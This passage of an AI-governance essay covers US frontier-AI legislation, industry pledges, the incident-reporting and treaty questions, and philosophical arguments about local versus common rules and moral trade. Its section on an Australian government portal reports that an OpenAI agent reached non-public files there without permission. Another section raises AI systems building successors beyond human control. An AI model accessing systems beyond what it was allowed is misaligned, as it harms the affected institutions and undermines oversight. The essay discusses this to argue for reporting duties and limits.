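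The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an early draft that would have blocked state laws for three years. The version introduced in July would bar states from placing new duties on these developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would also let the federal government restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026).

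Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, is rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would override only weaker state laws, so it would work like the minimum standard in the earlier example of two communities. Her Republican co-sponsor has not yet agreed to the changes. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December debate between a Utah legislator, the head of CCIA and a privacy advocate. None of them was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year.

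### Promises and talks

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal safety controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Gan notes that the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. In Gan's model, requiring every company to use 25 percent of its computing for safety, instead of 5 percent, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 54 percent, because the companies also race faster.

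Some company leaders have asked for a slower pace. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on speed, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, but evaluators alone don't slow companies down. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had a different emphasis in August, calling for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

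The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on advanced AI. The dialogue could reduce the enmity in the race model, but it sets no limits on development. Lau and colleagues report bipartisan support in Congress for tighter controls on chip exports to China. These controls may slow China down, but they may also convince it that it is in a race.

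The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both can inform governments but not bind them. Countries have struggled to agree even on statements of principle. The United States and Britain, for example, declined to sign the declaration from the 2025 AI summit in Paris.

### An Australian government portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government portal. The Australian government didn't learn of this until September, so it could not respond for about three months. Australians also had no say in how OpenAI, an American company, trained or tested its agent.

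Better security might have kept the agent out, so part of the remedy is local. But Australia could not have used its own law to supervise the agent's development in the United States. Tran describes an earlier case in which an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The claim did not go ahead, but even though it concerned only one person, it would have raised the difficult question of which country's courts and laws applied.

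Existing reporting duties might not have helped. Developers report to the state's emergency services office under California's law and to European authorities under the AI Act. Neither law requires them to inform Australia, and the incident might not have been serious enough to count under either. A common rule could require developers to tell an affected government within, say, 72 hours of discovering that their AI has entered its systems without permission. The rule would also need to make developers monitor their agents, because otherwise a company could avoid the deadline by not checking for intrusions.

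### What seems to need a common rule

Incident reporting is probably the easiest common rule to agree on. A government that wants AI to transform society and one that wants to ban most of it would both want to know when a foreign AI agent has accessed their files. The main drawback is embarrassment for the developer, though a report could also reveal a weakness to other attackers. Keeping reports confidential would reduce that risk.

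Limits on the most dangerous training are much harder to agree on. The clearest candidates are experiments in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human involvement, because people might lose control before anyone outside the company knew of a problem. Trahan's rewritten bill would require disclosure and audits of these experiments. A stronger rule would make developers stop unless they had shown outside inspectors that they could keep control.

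The pace of development is a value question. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn point out in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020) that people who care strongly about their own survival may want superintelligence soon, in case it can cure ageing before they die. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, about 255 million more people, or 3 percent of everyone alive, would die during the extra 51 months in Gan's slowest case. Someone who counted only people alive today should then accept the delay if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 3 percentage points. Someone who also cared about future generations would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction, while a person with a fatal illness might refuse it.

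Communities can't set the rules for developing AI entirely on their own, because the fastest developer largely sets the pace for everyone. But they would only need to share a minimum standard. A community could still go more slowly, or forbid the training of large models on its territory.

A limit also needs verification, since each side would otherwise suspect the other of racing in secret. Inspectors would have large sites to visit, as they do with chemical plants, because training the largest models requires great numbers of specialised chips. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Nvidia introduced the measure to enforce export controls, but similar checks could support a treaty. An agreement would initially need to cover only the places with enough chips for such training. If developers learned to build the same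 systems with fewer chips, it would have to cover many more places.

### What can differ

Most decisions about how people use AI don't need a common rule. One country's courts might let AI draft judgments in small disputes while another's require a human judge to write every word. One community might welcome AI companions for lonely people while its neighbour restricts them for fear that they keep people from making friends. Work is a partial exception because communities compete for firms, but a community that limits AI in its offices may decide that keeping jobs is worth losing business.

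Several American proposals divide the questions in a similar way. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the governors want Washington to oversee national and international risks, and states to govern how AI is used in areas they already oversee. The White House's framework would override conflicting state AI laws but leave states in charge of where data centres go and how state governments use AI, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. But if Utah can't manage a catastrophic risk alone because it crosses state lines, the United States may not be able to either, since the risk may also cross national borders.

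The EU's AI Act treats many uses of AI in education, hiring and the courts as high-risk and applies the same basic duties in all 27 member states. Shared rules let a company sell one approved hiring tool across the EU, and let workers keep the same protection when they move between countries. A localist might still ask why Portugal and Finland need the same rules for software that marks school essays.

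### The case against common rules

Common rules can stop states from trying ideas that others might adopt. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the June draft of the federal bill built on Illinois's requirement for independent audits and resembled three state frameworks in other ways. If Congress had barred state laws in 2025, it would have had fewer examples to copy. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator in the December debate, made a related objection to freezing state laws for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI".

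This argument works well for audits and reporting deadlines, which a state can change, but less well for dangerous training, where a failure may be permanent. Even there, variety in safety methods is useful. If every developer had to use the same test for dangerous behaviour, one flaw in the test would affect all of them.

Another danger is that AI companies could capture the regulator. They know the most about advanced AI, so they are likely to have a large part in writing any common rule, and they need to win over only one regulator instead of fifty. Signatories of the White House accord already meet regularly to set safety standards, which Gan notes may raise antitrust concerns. Outside auditors don't fully solve this problem if the companies choose and pay them, as Fiefia also pointed out.

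Common rules can also entrench the largest companies. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 0.025 percent of revenue for a developer with revenue of $20 billion, but 10 percent for one with revenue of $50 million. The FRONTIER Act is meant to avoid this by covering only developers with substantial research spending, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. However, fewer competitors usually mean less danger in the race model, so a safety regulator might welcome the same result that a competition regulator would try to prevent, even though it would leave more power in fewer hands.

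As with digital minds, a common rule for development would also spread its mistakes everywhere. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, and the FRONTIER Act would set its threshold ten times higher. Nobody knows which number is better. If developers found a way to build equally dangerous models with a hundredth of the computing, those models would fall below both thresholds. A world with several thresholds would have a better chance of catching the problem early. Bengio and colleagues call the general difficulty an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for proof can leave people exposed to serious harm.

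An expiry date would help with mistakes of this kind. For example, a limit on training could lapse after two years unless the participants renewed it based on better evidence. But, as with a moratorium on digital minds, computing power could build up while the limit was in force. Raising the limit in small steps would give developers less to gain from waiting, and inspectors could check the results of each step before allowing the next.

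## Does moral concern about what happens elsewhere make a question global?

A reckless training run in one country could kill people in another, so even people who favor local control can see why foreigners want a say. But people also have strong feelings about things abroad that will never affect them. Suppose a town lets residents marry their AI companions. Nobody elsewhere becomes poorer or less safe, but a devout man a thousand miles away finds the weddings degrading and wants them stopped.

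If an outsider's distress at a town's marriage law counts as a spillover, the law stops being a local question, and so does almost everything else. A localist could avoid this by giving no weight to people's moral concern about what happens elsewhere. But that would also dismiss objections to the torture of strangers elsewhere, so the localist needs a more careful answer.

### Mill and Dworkin on other people's business

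John Stuart Mill, who gave the classic statement of the harm principle in *On Liberty* (1859), foresaw that people would call their own outrage an injury. He replied that a man's attachment to his opinion deserves far more weight than another man's offence at his holding it, just as an owner's wish to keep his purse deserves more weight than a thief's wish to take it.

Mill applied the same reasoning to whole communities. Some of his contemporaries wanted to stop the Mormons in Utah from practising polygamy. Mill thought polygamy was unjust to women, but he denied that any community has a right to force another to be civilised. He thought outsiders should hold back as long as the Mormons left other nations alone and let dissatisfied members go, and the people who suffered under the law didn't ask for outside help. These conditions come close to Nozick's framework, and they assume that a victim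 can leave or call for help.

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a related distinction between personal preferences, which are about what I get to enjoy, and external preferences, which are about what other people should get. In one of his examples, a town has to choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Suppose 40 residents want to swim, 45 want to see plays, and 15 would use neither but think theatres are immoral. On personal preferences alone, the theatre wins by 45 to 40. If the external preferences of the other 15 also count, the pool wins by 55 to 45, and the theatregoers lose because some of their neighbours disapprove of theatres.

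Dworkin called this double counting, because each swimmer's wish gains weight from someone else's support for it. H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied that each of the 15 counts only once, like everyone else. Hart seems right about the arithmetic, but it is still troubling that people would get less because others despise their way of life.

A kind wish, such as wanting strangers' children to have enough food, is also an external preference, because it is about what other people get. Dworkin's approach can usually leave such wishes out without loss, because the children's own hunger already counts, but it fails when nobody counts the victim's own interests.

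### Sen's paradox

The economist Amartya Sen proved that leaving people free to decide their own affairs can conflict with doing what everyone prefers. This is a problem for a localist who hopes that communities could at least agree to do whatever all of them prefer. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen 1970) starts from trivial cases, such as the view that you should be free to have pink walls or sleep on your belly even if a "nosey" majority would rather you didn't. Sen's condition of minimal liberalism requires only that at least two people each have the final say over at least one such matter. Under the Pareto principle, if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should prefer it too. Sen showed that no rule can satisfy both requirements for every possible set of preferences.

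In his example, two men, usually called Prude and Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sex scenes.

| | Likes best | Second | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude alone should decide whether he reads the book or nobody does, and he would rather not read it, so "nobody" beats "Prude reads it". Lewd alone should decide whether he reads it or nobody does, and he wants to read it, so "Lewd reads it" beats "nobody". But both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so by the Pareto principle "Prude reads it" beats "Lewd reads it". Each of the three outcomes loses to another, so society has no best choice.

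The men agree for different reasons. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen's retelling, in which Lewd wants to corrupt Prude even more than he wants to enjoy the book, while Prude thinks there is less danger in reading it himself than in letting Lewd read it. If each man cared only about his own reading, Lewd would read the book, Prude wouldn't, and neither would have a complaint.

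The same thing can happen between communities. Suppose a company that makes erotic AI companions will open in at most one of two towns. The strict town wants it in neither, but would rather have it at home under close supervision than next door. The lax town would most like it to open in the strict town, because it wants that town to become more permissive. If each town decides for itself, the strict town refuses the company and the lax town accepts it, although both would have preferred it to open in the strict town. So localism can produce a result that every community likes less than an available alternative.

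Prude and Lewd could agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd won't. But Prude would be tempted to skip pages, so someone would have to watch him read.

Another way to avoid the conflict is to assume that people care less about what others do. Christian List's *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* (2004) finds that people with a republican view of freedom can't easily accept this solution, because they think a free person must not be subject to anyone else's will. They would hardly be satisfied with freedom that lasts only while their neighbours happen not to interfere. The conflict can also persist when people are allowed to describe the same event differently, as two towns might if one sees a killing and the other sees a program closing. Mapping Ignorance, a science blog, reports a proof of this by the philosopher Hun Chung.

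### Disapproval as a spillover

The devout man's distress is what economists call a "moralism", a term Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed introduced in 1972 for spillovers that consist purely of information. Langlois (2022) discusses moralisms in *Modularity, Identity, and the Constitutional Diagonal*. A person may feel outraged to hear from a third party that a stranger sold a kidney, or charged hurricane victims an exorbitant price for a generator, even though nothing physical reached him. Langlois regards this outrage as a real cost, but he still thinks there is a good case for letting people cause it, because nobody can measure it.

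A court can measure the smoke that drifts from one town into another, but it has no objective way to check whether the devout man is really distressed, or how much. If the law compensated him, many other people would have a reason to invent similar injuries. Langlois doubts that AI could solve this problem, because such harms often involve fundamental values.

In a simple version of his model, two groups each gain V from living by their own customs and lose e from knowing about the other's. If both are free to do as they like, each ends up with V − e. If each can veto the other's customs, both use the veto and end up with nothing. With V at 10 and e at 4, freedom leaves each group with 6. If e is 14, freedom leaves each with −4, and the vetoes are better. So a group that wants a ban has a strong reason to report an e of 14, whatever its actual loss.

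The earlier example of two communities with different safety rules has the same weakness if the only spillover is disapproval. The strict community could make its own rule the best standard for both by claiming to lose twice as much. Inspectors could check that claim if the harm were physical, but they couldn't check disapproval, so both communities would end up with the rule of whichever was more indignant.

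Moralisms persist even if we refuse to count them. Langlois notes that people who feel wronged may retaliate, try to change the rules, or move away from those who offend them. He cites the journalist Bill Bishop's finding that segregation by political party in American counties rose by 26 percent between 1980 and 2000. Such sorting spares people some irritation, but Bishop argues that like-minded groups grow more extreme. An archipelago of such communities might therefore have more moralisms in the long run, since people would still hear what other islands were doing.

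### Seals and pigs

Two tribunals have ruled on what a community may do about cruelty elsewhere. In 2009 the European Union banned most trade in seal products, largely because many Europeans found the hunts cruel. Canada and Norway complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The main trade treaty lets members restrict trade when this is "necessary to protect public morals". The WTO's Appellate Body accepted this defence in 2014, according to the organization's summary of *EC – Seal Products* (2021).

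The EU still lost the case because of an exception for hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities. The treaty forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination, and the exception mainly benefited hunters from Greenland. According to an article on Mondaq, the Appellate Body found that the EU hadn't properly compared the risk to seals in indigenous and commercial hunts. The EU had also given Greenland's hunters more guidance on how to qualify than it gave indigenous hunters elsewhere. It later tightened the exceptions and kept the ban.

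In the Seal Products dispute, the WTO's Appellate Body did not decide whether a member's public morals can extend to what happens outside its territory. ALAW's *The trade in Seal Products and the WTO* (2023) explains that the parties, perhaps surprisingly, had not argued the point. Serpin's *The Public Morals Exception After the WTO Seal Products Dispute* reports a fear that the ruling left the exception without boundaries, so that governments could use morality as a pretext for protecting their own industries.

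The American case concerned California's Proposition 12, which forbids the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small for them to lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around, or from the offspring of those pigs. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost falls on producers in other states, who argued that California was regulating their farms. The Supreme Court rejected their challenge in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The producers had conceded that the law treated Californian farms the same as others. The court also refused to strike down state laws just for having effects elsewhere, because virtually all state laws have "ripple effects" beyond the state's borders.

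Justice Neil Gorsuch added that judges have no way to weigh some producers' costs against Californians' moral interests, and that voters should make such choices. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. Justice Brett Kavanaugh disagreed. He thought California was trying to impose its moral preferences on the rest of the nation and had given other states a model to copy (Howe 2023, *Court upholds California animal-welfare law*). ReligiousLiberty.TV quotes one of his examples, of a state banning goods from companies that pay for their employees' abortions, or from companies that don't.

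Both rulings point to a middle position, in which a community may refuse to buy what it finds immoral but may not forbid people elsewhere to make it or sell it to others. The same approach would let a town refuse work done by digital minds that it believes are mistreated. It also partly solves the problem of invented distress, because objectors bear some of the cost of their refusal, as Californians do when they pay more for bacon. Requiring a community to treat local and foreign producers alike is another check, although it was a weak one in California because the state had few pig farmers who might object.

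Local bans on selling goods produced in ways residents object to give large markets much more influence than small ones. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork, so many farmers will change their barns to comply with the state's ban and keep them as customers. If a town of 5,000 people passed the same law, farmers would probably just stop selling there. Sales bans also do nothing for victims whose owners have nothing to sell, such as digital minds kept for their owners' amusement.

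### When there is a victim

Neither tribunal had to decide whether seals or pigs have interests of their own. The trade rule protects the morals of Europeans, and Gorsuch noted that the producers hadn't asked the court to treat harm to animals in other states as a separate ground for their challenge. But many people supported these laws for the sake of the animals, with very little concern for their own feelings.

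We can separate the two kinds of concern by imagining that the practice stays secret. If no outsider ever hears of the town's AI weddings, the devout man feels no distress and there is nothing left to remedy. If a town secretly tortures its prisoners, nobody abroad is upset either, but the prisoners suffer just as much.

The number of upset outsiders therefore matters much less than it seems. A billion people who dislike the weddings give the town no better reason to stop them than one person does. In the prisoners' case, a single witness might be enough to show that there is a reason to intervene, since that reason isn't the outsiders' horror.

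Mill's condition that outsiders wait until the sufferers request help fails when a prisoner has no way to send a message. When a victim can neither be heard nor leave, outsiders may have to act without a request. Moral concern then makes the question global, but for a reason already on the list of ways local settlement fails, so it doesn't need its own entry. Concern that doesn't involve a victim would leave the question local.

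This distinction doesn't settle who can be a victim, and the towns with digital clerks disagree about that too. Opponents of abortion believe they are defending someone who cannot speak, while supporters of abortion rights deny that there is anyone to defend. Colonial powers often claimed to be rescuing people from their own rulers. The devout man might say the weddings damage the couples' souls, although the couples could reply that they are adults and free to leave.

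Still, the requirement excludes many demands for a common rule. A person who wants one has to identify a being who suffers from the practice, explain how it suffers and show why it can't protect itself. Nobody could do that for pink walls or Lewd's reading. Many disputes would remain, but they would be about evidence and moral status rather than which community felt more strongly.

### A million galaxies

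Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) treats concern about distant places as an opportunity that a divided world would waste, whereas so far it has looked like a threat for localists to contain. A moral public good is something, such as an end to poverty in distant countries, that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. Once it exists, everyone who wanted it has what they wanted, including those who paid nothing.

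Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can use it for a private project, such as simulations of themselves, or for a shared good that all of them value, such as civilizations of happy people. Each person values a galaxy of their own private project a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, and doesn't care about anyone else's private project. If they act separately, they all choose their private projects, and each gets a value of 1. If they all choose the shared good instead, each gets a million galaxies that are each worth a thousandth as much to them, for a value of 1,000 per person.

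Everyone gains a thousandfold if all switch, but nobody has a reason to switch first. A person who switches alone gives up 1 and gains 0.001. Even if everyone else has switched, someone who keeps a private project gets 1,000.999 instead of 1,000.

Forethought had hoped that voluntary contracts could solve this problem, but found it surprisingly hard to escape. Suppose 1,000 people each value a dollar spent on the shared good at one cent, and a contract commits each signatory to pay a dollar if at least 90 percent of them sign. Each would get $9 of value for $1, but in Forethought's model the contract takes effect only about a third of the time, because everyone hopes that enough others will sign. With 100 million people who value the shared good a thousand times less, each would get $900 of value for $1, but the contract almost never succeeds. People with advanced technology might also alter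 their own minds to stop caring about the good, so that nobody could persuade them to pay for it.

Governments solve the problem by taxing people. Forethought therefore recommends spreading power widely, so that many people share the cost, while avoiding highly fragmented governance. It warns in particular against a world of millions of independent communities that nobody can compel to contribute. It prefers one government, or a fairly small number of them, with the power to tax.

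(Forethought also discusses a way to do without governments. On the theory of evidential cooperation in large worlds, a person who funds the shared good gets evidence that many similar minds across a vast universe are doing the same. Someone who accepted this would have no reason to leave the cost to others. But the theory depends on a disputed view of rational choice, so it would be risky to rely on it.)

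### How large does a community have to be?

The assumptions in Forethought's first example imply a minimum community size, though Forethought doesn't calculate it. If a community of n people can bind its members, and all of them switch to the shared good, each gives up 1 and gains n/1,000. The switch is therefore worthwhile for any community of more than a thousand people, whatever people outside it do.

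| Size of each community | What each member gains if only that community switches | Does it switch? | What everyone gets if all communities are this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | No | 1 |
| 500 | 0.5 | No | 1 |
| 2,000 | 2 | Yes | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | Yes | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | Yes | 1,000 |

A hundred towns of 10,000 people would thus do as well as a single world government. No town would need to trust the others, because each would gain by switching even if all the others refused. In this example, localism fails only when communities have a thousand members or fewer.

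Members could undermine this result by leaving. A member who took his galaxy to a place without the tax would get back a private project worth 1 and lose only 0.001 of the shared good. If everyone could do that, the towns would soon have nothing to tax. They would need to charge people who leave, as Alexander's UniGov does, and other communities would have to help collect the charge. But a community could also use a heavy charge to trap members who wanted to leave for other reasons.

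The answer changes in Forethought's second example, where 10 billion people have $10,000 each. Their returns from basic goods diminish steeply, and beyond those basics each person values a dollar spent on private projects 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good. Forethought calculates that if they act separately, they spend $4 trillion on basics, $96 trillion on private projects and nothing on the shared good. If they act together, they spend $1 trillion on basics and $99 trillion on the shared good.

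By the same reasoning as before, a community now needs more than 5 billion members before it gains by funding the good alone. About half of humanity would have to act together, so there could be only one such community. Forethought's formula also shows what would happen if 6 billion people formed one and the other 4 billion stayed out:

| Arrangement | Value to each person who contributes | Value to each person who doesn't |
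|---|---|---|
| Nobody funds the shared good | – | 260 |
| 6 billion people fund it | 308 | 552 |
| All 10 billion fund it | 505 | – |

The 6 billion are better off than before, but the people who stayed out gain far more, and joining would lower their value from 552 to 505. In a world of large blocs, each bloc could therefore wait for the others to form the majority that contributes, so that no majority forms.

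How large a community must be depends on what people value. Forethought considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible. A town could be large enough at the low end, and a medium-sized country in the middle. The argument requires something close to a world government only at the high end. Nobody knows how people who own galaxies would want to use them.

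### If people's values have a different shape

All these calculations assume that people's preferences are linear, meaning they value the thousandth galaxy of something as much as the first. Forethought thinks this is reasonably likely for very rich people, who will already have satisfied their other wants, but is very unsure.

People today behave more as if they spend a fixed share of their money on moral causes. When they learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they thought, they rarely give it a much larger part of their income. If future people are like this, acting together won't make them spend more on the shared good, and the size of their communities won't affect how much they spend.

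In other cases, people may care less about each additional galaxy they use for private projects. A single ruler would then need fewer galaxies to satisfy their private wishes than a million people would, and might leave more for the shared good. Suppose there are 2 million galaxies, and each person wants one for private use before giving any away. The ruler would give away all but one, while a million people would give away only half between them. Forethought found that coordination never reduced spending on the shared good in the cases it checked, but that spreading power more widely sometimes did.

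People may also value each additional galaxy devoted to the shared good less than the one before. A town of 10,000 would then have less reason to contribute once other towns had, and the towns might start waiting for one another to contribute, as individuals do.

Forethought also doubts that people would always choose the most widely shared good. Someone who values their nation's benefit a hundred times as much as humanity's would rather pool resources with a billion compatriots than with 10 billion people from everywhere. And some shared goods might be bad. For example, a large majority could agree to punish wrongdoers excessively, and coordination would help them do it.

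Adding up preferences this way can even justify a ban. Suppose one of the million galaxy owners is a hermit whose private project all the others find slightly repugnant. If each of them dislikes it a thousandth as much as the hermit enjoys it, their total dislike is about a thousand times his enjoyment. A government that decided only by these totals would stop him, which is what Mill and Dworkin wanted to prevent.

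A localist can accept the tax but reject the ban, because everyone in Forethought's example gains from the tax by their own standards, while the ban makes the hermit worse off. Real taxes rarely meet that condition, since governments also make people pay for goods they don't value, as Forethought acknowledges. If a government exempted those people, everyone would have a reason to say they don't value the goods.

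## Can communities agree on a common rule without sharing a morality?

The galaxy owners in Forethought's example have very different private projects, but they all value the same shared good, so they have a common reason to pay for it. Communities that need a common rule for AI often won't have a common reason to adopt it, but they may still be able to agree on the rule.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a ban on simulating a living person without their consent as one possible limit on the design of digital minds. A devout community might support the ban because it thinks a copy insults the soul, and a liberal community might support it because it thinks a copy violates privacy. Even people who are sure that software feels nothing could support the ban as a protection against fraud, and nobody would have to change their mind about consciousness.

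### Agreeing on a rule but not on the reasons

The best-known agreement of this kind is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. During the drafting, UNESCO asked thinkers from many traditions what human rights rest on. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part, recalled that someone was surprised to see people with violently opposed ideologies agree on a list of rights. Those people replied that they agreed on the rights as long as nobody asked them why.

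The diplomats who wrote the text avoided the question too. Brazil wanted the first article to say that God created human beings in his image, the same doctrine that the Ohio legislator cited against AI consciousness, but the final text doesn't mention God. Leaving out the reasons didn't remove every disagreement. Saudi Arabia abstained, partly because it objected to a right to change one's religion. The declaration wasn't legally binding, and governments took until 1966 to finish the treaties that turned most of it into law.

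The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such a result an incompletely theorized agreement. Judges on the same court often agree on who should win a case even when they hold different theories of law. Sunstein thinks people can live together more easily if they settle particular cases and leave their deepest disagreements alone.

The philosopher John Rawls hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same political principles, each for moral reasons found within their own view. He considered this more stable than a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps because it is currently useful. The difference could matter a great deal for AI, which may shift the balance of power quickly. A country that accepts limits on dangerous training only because its rivals are equally strong may abandon them once it is ahead.

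However, people who accept a rule only to keep the peace can later come to believe in it. Mill wanted outsiders to leave the polygamous Mormons alone, but the US government intervened. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) recounts that the church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage in 1890, and that most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. A localist could hardly recommend such intervention, but the case suggests that people sometimes find their own reasons for a rule after living under it.

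An agreement without shared reasons is most likely to fail when a new case comes up. Suppose a company wants to simulate someone who died last year. The devout community still objects. The liberal one may think the dead have little privacy, and the people worried about fraud may be satisfied with a label. The communities would have to negotiate again or let a court decide, which would have to choose among the reasons the agreement left out. AI will probably produce such cases faster than treaties usually deal with them.

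### Moral trade

Communities that can't agree on a rule may still be able to exchange concessions. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines the term as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria cares most about animal suffering and Paul about global poverty. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to the poor. Paul still thinks animals don't matter morally, but both believe the deal has made the world better.

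Trade can work even between opponents. If one person plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control and another plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against it, the gifts largely cancel out. They might prefer to send the combined $2,000 to a charity they both like.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one town believes digital minds can suffer and would gain 20 if a second town ended painful training. The second town would lose only 3 by ending it. The second town is devout and would gain 15 if the first town stopped its chatbot missionaries, while the first would lose 4 by stopping them. If both stop, the first town gains 16 and the second gains 12, without having to agree about consciousness or religion.

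Each town has to trust the other in two ways. Factual trust is confidence that the other side is keeping its promise. Inspections and deposits that a town loses if it cheats can help. Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other side wouldn't have done the same thing without the deal. If the second town was about to replace its painful method with a cheaper one anyway, the first town gave up its missionaries for nothing. Ord thinks contracts can't do much about this problem.

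There have been few organised moral trades between strangers. In the 2000 American presidential election, websites helped Ralph Nader supporters in swing states swap votes with Al Gore supporters in safe ones. A federal appeals court later ruled that honest swaps without payment were protected speech. In 2012, another site, Repledge, planned to take equal donations meant for opposing parties and give the money to charity instead, but it closed before making any trades, apparently because of unresolved legal questions.

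### Threats and the limits of compromise

Forethought expects advanced AI to make moral trade much easier, because AI delegates could search for good bargains and write contracts that nobody can break. The gains would be largest between groups that want different things. For example, most people might want a pleasant, familiar kind of society, while a minority wants as much well-being as possible. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted if the majority had the Milky Way and the minority had all the other galaxies we can reach.

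Groups with similar ideals may find it harder to trade than groups with different ones. If two communities both want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods, every galaxy one gets is lost to the other. Either might bargain more easily with a community that mainly wants to preserve nature. Sometimes the same resources can serve both sides, as when people who value happiness and people who value wisdom create a society that is both happy and wise. But if each side always wants more resources and has very exact ideas about how to use them, compromise may achieve little more than dividing the resources would.

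A community can also use what others care about against them. Suppose the second town has never used painful training, but threatens to run a million suffering minds unless the first town pays it. Whether or not the first town pays, it is worse off than if the second town had never existed. People who care about suffering are easy to threaten in this way, and with digital minds, carrying out the threat could take few resources.

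If even a few threats were carried out, the harm could outweigh the gains from trade. A given amount of computing might be able to create suffering that is 100 times as bad as the best alternative use is good. If so, using 1 percent of all computing to create suffering would cancel out all the good done with the other 99 percent. Forethought doesn't claim to know the ratio and says it hasn't looked deeply into threats. It also doubts that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

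Ord is less worried about a related problem, that people will start behaving badly in the hope of being paid to stop. He argues that if offering such payments made things worse overall, people would stop offering them. This may discourage opportunists, but a community that has committed to a threat might carry it out to protect its reputation. So moral trade needs at least one common rule from the start, against creating harm in order to be paid to remove it. To enforce this rule, a court would have to decide what the community would have done without the prospect of payment, which is the problem of counterfactual trust again.

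Trade also leaves out anyone who has nothing to offer. Digital minds in the second town benefit only because people in the first town care about them. A few sympathetic people could do a lot of good if better treatment took few resources, but if nobody with resources cared, no trade would take place.

### Agreements that others can join later

Some communities can also adopt a rule among themselves and invite the rest to join. Suppose ten communities of equal size all dislike painful training, and each values a ban in its own territory at 6. A community with a ban loses 1.2 in business to each community without one, so it loses 10.8 if it acts alone and less as others join.

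| Communities with the ban | Result for each member | Result for each outsider | Result for each outsider if members restrict trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 4.8 | 10.8 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 6.0 | – | – |

Without trade restrictions, no community wants to join the ban. If nine have joined, for example, the last outsider gets 10.8 by staying out and only 6 by joining. All ten would be better off with a universal ban than with none, but each would rather stay out while the others adopt it.

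The last column assumes that every member restricts trade with outsiders, and that this costs each outsider 1 unit per member. An outsider facing five members now gets 1.0 by staying out and 1.2 by becoming the sixth. From then on, joining becomes steadily more attractive. The communities could therefore sign a treaty that takes effect only once six have ratified it, so that nobody has to go first. (The example ignores what the restrictions cost the members themselves.)

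The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, works roughly this way. To take effect, it needed at least eleven ratifications from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals it controls, and it restricted members' trade in those chemicals with outsiders. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. By contrast, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is still not in force, because it can't take effect until 44 named states all ratify it, so any one of them can block it.

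A treaty on dangerous AI training could start with the places that have most of the specialised chips, and members could refuse to supply chips or cloud computing to outsiders. Refusing supply would fail against a country that could make its own chips and didn't value the rule. In the example, a community that didn't care at all about painful training would get 1.8 by staying out of a group of nine and nothing by joining. The members would have to restrict trade more severely or pay that community to join.

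Latecomers may also resent a rule they had no part in writing. A group of rich countries could use the same restrictions to spread its own morality, and a poor country that depended on the group's chips would have little choice. The founders could reduce this unfairness by letting new members renegotiate some terms, though that would put the existing agreement at risk.

### Postponing what can't be undone

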